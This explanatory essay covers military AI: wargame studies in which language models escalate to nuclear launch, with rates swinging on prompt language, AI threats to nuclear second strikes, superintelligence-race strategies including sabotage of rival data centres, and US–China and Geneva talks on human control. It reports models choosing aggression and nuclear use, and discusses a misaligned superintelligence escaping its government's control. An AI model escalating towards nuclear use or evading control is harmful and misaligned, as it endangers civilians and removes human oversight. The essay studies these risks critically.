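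Neither study gave the same scenarios to people. The closest comparison is an experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed. But the players had no nuclear options, so the experiment cannot show whether models would use nuclear weapons sooner than people would. Rivera and colleagues cite research from before chatbots which found that heavily automated wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use. One proposed explanation is that computers leave out the moral and human consequences of war.

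#### How much the wording matters

Small changes in the instructions can have very large effects. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory at no risk. Touchent presented it as a board game because several models refuse to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. With the English prompt, the rate was 93 per cent when the model was told to reason in English and 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

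Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as an opportunity. They reran part of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with a small model, Mistral 7B. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

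That conclusion seems too confident. It rests on tests of one small model in one scenario, and the proposed remedy works only if the people writing the instructions want restraint. If fewer than 50 words can halve a model's aggression, a careless prompt might also double it. Touchent's instruction to reason in English more than doubled aggression without mentioning war.

#### What the games leave out

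Games like these can expose faults in a model before a military staff relies on it. GPT-5.2, for example, would have seemed very restrained to anyone who tested it only without deadlines. But the games can't be used to estimate how likely a nuclear war is, because the countries are usually invented, nobody dies, and the players don't have to live with the consequences. The models also go out of date quickly, and OpenAI has already replaced GPT-5.2.

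No state is known to let a model decide on nuclear use. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, and that he expects more of this. A person would still have to accept the advice, but automation bias weakens that safeguard, especially when there are only minutes to decide.

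### How AI could weaken second-strike capability

For a long time, China had so few nuclear weapons that its ability to retaliate after an attack depended on keeping their number secret, so an attacker could not be sure of having destroyed them all. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes how secrecy stopped being enough as American detection improved. China then developed mobile land-based missiles and submarine-launched missiles.

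AI might help an attacker find those missiles by comparing satellite images, radar readings and intercepted signals much faster than analysts can. The Maven system already combines sources in this way to find conventional targets.

This could lead to a build-up, because a modest improvement in the attacker's search can double the number of weapons the defender thinks it needs. If a country has N launchers and an attacker can find and destroy each with probability p, then on average N × (1 − p) will survive. With 100 launchers and p = 0.90, that is ten. If better software raises p to 0.95, only five survive, and the country needs 200 launchers to get back to ten.

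Another response is to launch as soon as sensors report an attack, before the enemy's missiles arrive. This needs no extra weapons, but it leaves leaders only minutes to discover that a warning is false. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

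### The review of Chinese papers

On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published its own review, by correspondent Chris Buckley, of more than 100 recent papers by Chinese military and civilian researchers. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) is one of several reports that summarise the review.

Many of the papers express the fear that American AI could find, track and help to destroy China's nuclear missiles before China could retaliate. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing suggest that AI and other technologies could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, faster American decisions would leave China's leaders to choose between launching on warning and risking their whole arsenal.

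Experts interviewed by the newspaper described similar fears. 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese news report, quotes Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, as saying China worries that any weapon could be attacked as soon as it leaves its hiding place. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said China has to consider the combination of AI reconnaissance, precise strikes and missile defence. If only a few missiles survived a strike, they might not get through the defences. For example, if five survived and the defences stopped four, China would have one left.

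The review is good evidence of what Chinese researchers worry about, but weaker evidence of what China's leaders believe, because it includes no official statement from Beijing. It also does not show that AI can already find mobile or hidden missiles. An earlier study by CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, at times relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. The study compared their worries to the Cold War "missile gap". The officers who plan for nuclear war may not share these exaggerated fears.

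AI also cannot have started China's nuclear build-up, which Xi began about a decade ago, before chatbots or Maven were a concern. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* cites the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of about 620 Chinese warheads today and a Pentagon forecast of about 1,000 by 2030. China has also built some 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July it test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) looks beyond technical threats to political motives, including China's wish for the United States to accept the legitimacy of its political system. Fear of AI is probably an additional reason to build more weapons, and could become a more important one.

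### Why a successful first strike would still be hard

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubt that AI will make such an attack possible. Even very good software may fail to spot a mobile missile under a bridge or pick out a submarine from the ocean's background noise. The attacker would then have to destroy hundreds of targets on land, at sea and in the air at once, with no room for error.

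The earlier arithmetic also supports them. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only about 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, it is still only about 37 per cent. No sensible leader would start a nuclear war on those odds. But the attacker's opponents will be less reassured than they should be, because they have to guess the chance of destroying each launcher and have good reason to guess high.

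An attacker that finds a mobile launcher must still be able to hit it if it moves. A missile from the American mainland takes about half an hour to reach China, and a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away by then. Deciding to strike within 90 seconds would not shorten the missile's flight. The attacker would have to keep tracking the truck and redirect the weapon in flight, or use weapons based much closer to the target. Submarines can move too, and a single one may carry enough warheads to destroy several cities.

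Defenders could also use AI to predict when satellites will pass overhead, plan movements that are hard to guess, or design decoys that fool image-recognition software. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Chinese military institutes are studying whether AI can protect China's nuclear forces. The Rocket Force, which controls most of the country's nuclear missiles, is also exploring how AI could help missiles get past enemy defences. Even if better detection gives the attacker an advantage for a while, the defender will probably adapt.

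AI might make false alarms less dangerous by checking a satellite's warning against radar and other sensors before the warning reaches a leader. But designers would have to train and test the system mostly on simulations, because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, and it could fail in conditions they had not thought to simulate. Two Chinese military institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false information, so some of the researchers who fear American AI also distrust China's own.

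### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some form of this commitment. The promise was useful because it ruled out the most frightening use of AI without requiring either side to give up much. No formal talks followed, although in November 2026 Trump and Xi reportedly reached a wider understanding on human involvement in major military decisions.

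The promise of human control covers only the final decision. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told The New York Times that AI will now shape everything that informs a leader's decision on whether to launch. A president could keep the promise and still decide in 90 seconds, based on a warning, a target list and options that software had produced. Real human control would also require time and an independent way to check the warning.

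US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, has said it wants to use AI to improve its decision-making. AI could sort sensor data or prepare plans without choosing whether to launch. If this gave a president more time to think, it would make a mistaken launch less likely. Other nuclear-armed states are also integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications (Yuan, 2026).

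Arms control currently offers little reassurance. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire on 5 February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. The United States has a military stockpile of about 3,700 warheads and Russia has about 4,400, and each deploys around 1,800. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Xi has not accepted Trump's calls for China to join arms control commitments. According to Zhao, China's position is that it and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before they turn to nuclear issues.

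Fear of AI gives Xi another reason to refuse a limit on warheads. A country can accept a limit more easily if it knows how many of its warheads would survive an attack. China has far fewer than the United States and Russia, and if its leaders think American software is getting better at finding them, they will want to keep the option of building more.

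## Proposals for the race to superintelligence

Some American officials and researchers believe that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state or group of states could resist it. People who take this idea seriously have proposed four responses: winning the race, threatening to sabotage rivals' projects, agreeing to stop, and slowing down alone while still ahead.

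### Winning the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for winning in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. By about 2027, AI could do the work of an AI researcher.
2. Millions of copies could then make a decade's progress in a year or less, and superintelligence would soon follow.
3. Superintelligence would speed up weapons research too, so a lead of a year or two, or perhaps only months, could decide a war.
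4. If China won, its government could make its dictatorship permanent and extend it abroad.
5. The United States therefore has to stay well ahead, protect its laboratories from spies and eventually bring the work under government control.

Aschenbrenner also thought winning was the safest course, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to spend extra months on alignment at the most dangerous moment. Once China saw that it could not catch up, Washington could offer it a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

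In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to develop artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. President Trump summed up the premise in November 2026 as "whoever wins SI wins". He had already said almost the same about "AI" by September, so he may have meant AI in general rather than superintelligence.

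Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to large gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. For the plan to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its rules, or disarm it with tolerable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

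Supporters of racing can reply that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and that a world run from Beijing would be worse than one run from Washington. This reply is much stronger if China is racing too. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Beijing's refusal to import most of the H200 chips it could have bought supports their doubt, since a government racing to superintelligence would probably have taken them. But Chinese companies keep releasing better models whether or not their government is racing, so an American government that slowed down could not count on Chinese progress stopping.

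### Why racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman named their paper *The Manhattan Trap* because they think the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it self-defeating. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and assume that governments act rationally to survive.

A rival that also believes superintelligence could defeat every foreign army will see an American project as a threat to its existence. It may attack before the project succeeds, as supporters of the race would want to do in its place. A system that powerful would also make loss of control more dangerous, because it could probably defeat its own government if it turned out to be misaligned. Even if it stayed under control, whoever commanded it would no longer need the consent of voters, courts or soldiers, so winning the race could end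 democracy in the winning country.

Rendall and colleagues' "triple risk", which partly overlaps with this, consists of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. They point out that at most one country can win the race, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. They worry less about a calculated attack than about a war that starts through confusion. Since outsiders can't easily measure how capable a country's AI is, both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. One side might not know that the other had already broken into its computers. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis.

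A race would also leave less time for alignment research and make it harder for the two countries to share what they learn. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These are opinions about a future technology, so they are weak evidence of how likely the danger is, but it is hard to dismiss when so many researchers hold them.

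The argument about war has a weakness that Rendall and colleagues partly acknowledge. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and a government that does not believe in it has no reason to start a war over it. The United States could then build it first without provoking an attack. However, the same disbelief would make leaders careless about losing control of AI. It would also be unwise for a president relying on Beijing's disbelief to say publicly that the winner takes everything.

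The trap argument is therefore strongest against people who hold Aschenbrenner's view and expect China to come to share it. It is weaker against someone who wants to stay ahead in AI for ordinary commercial and military reasons, because a moderate advantage would give a rival much less reason to attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that rivals would attack a project that threatened to dominate them, and propose using the prospect of attack as a deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is the former Google chief executive whose company makes drones for Ukraine, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which a state that launches a nuclear attack can expect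 to be destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to build superintelligence alone can expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished.

In practice it would work something like this:

1. **Detection.** Intelligence agencies watch a rival's data centres, chip purchases and researchers, using satellites, hackers and informants.
2. **Judgement.** Officials decide that a project has crossed a red line, for example by letting AI carry out AI research with no people involved.
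3. **Warning.** They tell the rival to stop, ideally by pointing to a list of responses that both sides already know.
4. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers spoil a training run or quietly damage the equipment.
5. **Open cyberattack.** If that fails, they disable the data centre's power or cooling.
6. **Physical attack.** As a last resort, they bomb the data centre, or threaten something worse.

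If two rival governments each expect the other to sabotage any bid for superintelligence, neither should bother to start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this deterrence already exists, because no great power would sit and wait for another to dominate it. They want governments to make it more predictable by agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection. They recommend deterrence alongside export controls and investment in domestic chip production.

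#### Can rivals see what is happening?

Large data centres are easy to find from space, but it is hard to tell what programs they are running. In November 2026 METR, a research group that tests frontier models, reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and could say only very roughly that its pace had doubled. Anthropic said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. If invited researchers and the company's own staff cannot measure the acceleration precisely, a foreign intelligence agency will probably find it even harder.

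Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that spies don't have to be precise, and that AI companies have been poor at keeping secrets. But the companies' secrecy may be improving. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has moved its most sensitive models onto highly restricted computers and plans to protect more of its research in the same way. This makes it harder for a rival to steal a model, but also harder to check that the model is harmless. MAIM requires companies to prevent theft while letting foreign observers see enough to stay calm.

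#### Where is the red line?

A nuclear launch is a single event that both sides would recognise, whereas AI improves gradually and evaluators can measure it in many ways. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all. When Anthropic's pace doubled, METR attributed most of the increase to AI models. A strict Chinese planner could say that AI had already begun to build AI and that the Americans had crossed the line, while a more relaxed planner could point out that people still run the research. A red line this open to argument won't reliably stop anyone, and a government could cross it without realising.

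#### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Suppose China's leaders think an American project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in American domination. They believe that bombing the data centre would end the danger but has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, which they consider three times as bad as domination. If domination counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.10 from waiting and 0.15 from attacking, so they wait. They would attack only if the chance of domination rose above 15 per cent. A threat to bomb therefore becomes believable only when the evidence is already strong, and if AI is improving itself very quickly, that may leave little time to warn anyone.

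Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, when it feared that the balance was shifting. MAIM's threat of physical attack is thus either not credible enough to deter or credible only when the danger of war is acute. Covert sabotage is a much more credible threat, though it would probably only delay a project spread over many sites. It could also backfire, because large training runs sometimes fail by themselves, and a government that expects sabotage may blame its rival for a software bug.

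Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy analysts, concluded in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work. They seem to be right that it wouldn't keep the peace, but the proposal still usefully describes what governments might try if they came to believe a decisive advantage was possible. It would also be sensible for governments to agree in advance not to panic over a failed training run, whatever else they did.

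### Stopping together

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to pause frontier AI research before either has a reason to attack. In the group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the two countries pause for a couple of years and build safeguards, according to Semafor's *View*. Semafor's writer thinks existing models could produce years of economic growth even if frontier development stopped today.

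The proposal assumes that both governments fear losing control of AI more than they want to dominate, and that each can check whether the other is complying. Compliance is easiest to check through hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. The parties could register the chips, keep them in known buildings and let inspectors examine how they are used. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, published a draft agreement of this kind in November 2025. Under the draft, the parties would track chips, limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

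The ban on research is necessary because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, a project that takes 80,000 chips today would take 10,000 in three years and 1,250 in six. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Research is also harder to monitor than chips, because inspectors can count the chips in a building but can hardly check what every computer scientist is thinking about. An agreement could therefore delay superintelligence for several years but could not last indefinitely.

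Its supporters can reply that several years may be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs China's agreement. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

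The political objection is harder to answer than the technical one. Semafor's writer thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside greed and self-interest. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is also a discouraging precedent. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy but intended to keep its own bombs until inspections were in place. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to open its territory while the Americans were still ahead. A Chinese government could likewise see an AI pause as freezing the American lead.

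Many people in the industry want at least the option of slowing down. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, which they said did not yet exist. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which probably helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

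Rendall and colleagues suggest joint research on AI safety as a fallback. Neither side would have to limit its programme or admit inspectors, and whoever reached superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it. This would make the race less dangerous without ending it. But some safety research also makes models more useful, so each government would still worry about what it was sharing.

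### Slowing alone: Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Associated Press, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Pretraining was due to start in November but would instead begin in January, or later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

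Mathur reports that the company is using the time to move more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and is revising the data and exercises it uses for training. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable.

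The case for slowing down unilaterally depends on having some lead to spare and using the time well. Amodei also hopes that good practice will spread to other companies. He called six weeks "substantial" because he says the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind them. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

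Lifland's group expected less from the delay. Its forecasters estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks. The effect is small because other companies keep working and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, so when training starts the model may benefit from what its researchers learned while they waited. The estimate relies on a forecast of future progress and could easily be wrong by a large factor, but even a figure ten times higher would be under a month. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

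The estimate measures only time, but fixing 18,000 flaws could make model theft less likely even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. So the delay may have made Anthropic's next model safer while doing almost nothing to slow the industry.

The size of the delay is also hard to know. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. It adds that the company had already told prospective investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

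Doubts about motive matter more abroad, because a slowdown meant to reassure a rival has to look sincere. When Anthropic called in June for companies to slow down or pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the November announcement. An index provider was also adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, though it does suggest that they weren't worried by it.

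Anthropic's history shows how competition weakens promises to pause alone. PC Gamer reported that the company had dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if its safeguards were not ready, because its rivals would carry on regardless. The November delay is a smaller version of the pause that policy promised. There is some evidence that restraint can spread, however. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the same day. But supporting regulation is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than postponing a model.

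We can infer only a little from this about what would happen if a whole country slowed down. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so the US lead over China hardly changes if one of them overtakes it. A government could stop every company under its control, which should produce a much longer delay but would also reduce the lead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei underestimates that lead, and that fear of China is therefore not a strong objection to slowing down. He would also like Amodei to say whether a universal pause would be desirable, because the answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition is about China.

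### How decisive would a lead be?

Winning, deterrence and the trap all depend on how much a state could do with a lead, and the other two proposals become easier if the answer is "not much". For a lead of a few months to become lasting dominance, several things would have to be true:

- AI progress speeds up so much that a few months make an enormous difference.
- The leader can turn discoveries into working weapons before its rivals catch up.
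- Rivals cannot steal or copy the system in time.
- The new weapons can defeat nuclear deterrents, including submarines.
- The leader keeps control of its own AI.

The importance of speed is easy to see with some arithmetic. If the follower goes through the same acceleration as the leader, it reaches each stage the same number of months later, but more happens in those months. The table shows how much progress at today's pace each lead would represent:

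| Lead | Today's pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 5.8 years |
| 12 months | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |

Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive advantage was the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. For a seven-month lead to equal 20 years of progress at the current pace, progress would have to be about 34 times as fast. That is well beyond the tenfold acceleration he expected in AI research, although he thought superintelligence would go on to transform other fields.

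METR's doubling is the best evidence so far that acceleration has begun. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. However, Mother Jones notes that Anthropic redacted the most important data. METR also measured progress on well-specified tests, and a laboratory can get faster at those without a matching increase in how fast shipyards build submarines.

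OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) considers a much greater acceleration, in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the technology would have made a century's progress, far beyond anything the designers of America's newest missile submarines had planned for. The scenario is meant as an illustration rather than a prediction. The national security experts interviewed for the paper often said that the deciding factor would be how well armed forces adopted AI. The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command fits that view, since it needs a year and an act of Congress before it can open.

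So far, followers have kept up, including Chinese developers with far fewer chips. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up a large part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. If a four-month wait can use up much of a lead, leads at today's pace are short and hard to turn into power over others.

The United States had a much longer lead in nuclear weapons than any AI developer has had in AI. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own. Yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and the United States did not use the bomb to impose its terms. It had only a few dozen bombs at the time, and its leaders were reluctant to fight another war.

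The comparison with atomic bombs may be misleading, though, if AI begins to improve itself without human help, because atomic bombs could not design better bombs. The political scientist James Fearon thinks rivals could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that people trying to predict what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans would defeat them. This is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it gives governments no particular reason to expect that a superintelligence would support them.

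## Limits on military AI: the Shenzhen and Geneva talks

A joint halt to superintelligence would take far more agreement than the United States and China have reached. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they reportedly agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions made by AI, but neither government has published any terms. Two days later, at the end of a conference in Geneva, the parties to an international weapons treaty gave themselves two more years to draft rules on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

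### What Trump and Xi agreed

The fullest account comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who gave an interview to CNBC the day after the meeting. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, he describes the agreement in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
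- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Bessent seems to treat these as the same promise, but the first would cover a drone's choice of which car to attack, while the third covers only the decision to begin a large operation and would let software make every choice after that.

Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*, the White House did not respond when The Epoch Times asked for more detail. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

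China's official account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version, but it does not mention military use, and Xinhua presents it as a call by Xi rather than an agreement between the two men. By contrast, both governments' accounts of the Lima meeting included the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. Xi may have accepted the wider promise in private and preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound more specific than it was.

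Russia has not joined the understanding. Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day, and the three issued a short peace declaration. It covers nuclear risks, fuel supplies, United Nations reform and the International Criminal Court, but not AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

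Washington and Beijing have also not publicly defined what they are limiting. In September the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence" in November. A written agreement would have to specify whether the term included a chatbot that summarises intelligence, a program that ranks targets or the guidance software in a cheap drone. It would also have to define a "major" military action.

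### A strike that would satisfy the words

Suppose a general orders an attack on missile launchers in a city. Software proposes 200 targets, and one officer has an hour to approve them, which allows 18 seconds for each. For each target, the officer sees a small satellite image labelled "launcher", but not its date or the reason for the label. One of the 200 is a water tanker parked outside a clinic. The officer approves the whole list and the drones attack.

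A person ordered the operation and a person approved every target, so the attack satisfies all three of Bessent's descriptions. But the officer had no real chance to understand the recommendation about the tanker or to refuse it. Under the third description, the officer would not be needed, because the general could launch the operation and let the drones choose their own targets.

The 18 seconds are plausible, since Israeli officers described spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A useful agreement would therefore need to cover, for example, how much time and information the reviewer gets and whether anyone can still call off the attack.

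Nothing in Bessent's account would require the Pentagon to tighten its rules on autonomous weapons or drop its planned Autonomous Warfare Command. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has passed neither.

The understanding may still be useful as a starting point. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before the trip, Bessent said the two sides would advance a new dialogue on sharing methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control. They also planned a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. If American aircraft took off towards another Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, the channel could let Washington explain the error before anyone opened fire.

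Bessent's claim that human involvement had "nothing to do with competition" is hard to accept, because checking a target takes time, and Liao says the People's Liberation Army wants AI so that it can act faster than its adversaries. Each side will find the promise of human involvement easy to keep until it thinks that keeping it could lose a battle.

### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

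The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The detailed rules are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons, and a country can join some without joining others.

The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that all the others support. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the organisation's Verity Coyle blames years of stalemate on states "weaponizing" this rule. But consensus has a serious purpose, because a ban that Russia and the United States had voted against would probably not restrain either of them, and a country is more likely to obey a rule it helped to write.

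Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention for 13 years. Before the conference in November, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open, so it could be anything from a treaty to a set of guidelines.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The convention's seventh review conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November, after a night of negotiations. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted it to allow one year to negotiate a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

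Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent tougher limits. Press accounts of the conference do not describe Israel's role, but Israel had argued in earlier rounds that existing law was enough.

That argument has some force. Armed forces must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. American diplomats have also previously argued that better guidance could spare civilians, which is plausible for a drone that can tell a tank from a bus. But a treaty could permit such guidance and still ban drones that hunt for people, so the point is a better argument for careful drafting than for having no treaty.

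In 2018 China's delegates called for a ban on the *use* of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development, but they described such weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover hardly any that an army would want to buy. A weapon would need all five of these characteristics: it kills, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it starts, attacks indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. A drone with an off switch would fall outside the description. It is unclear what position China's delegates took this November. Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight* reports that in September Dong cited military misuse as a reason for countries to discuss rules for AI, but he made no specific proposal on autonomous weapons.

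Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, even though its own forces are testing drones that select their targets. A country fighting for survival can evidently want limits that would also bind its enemy. Ukraine risked little by taking this position, however, since everyone knew Russia would probably block the proposal.

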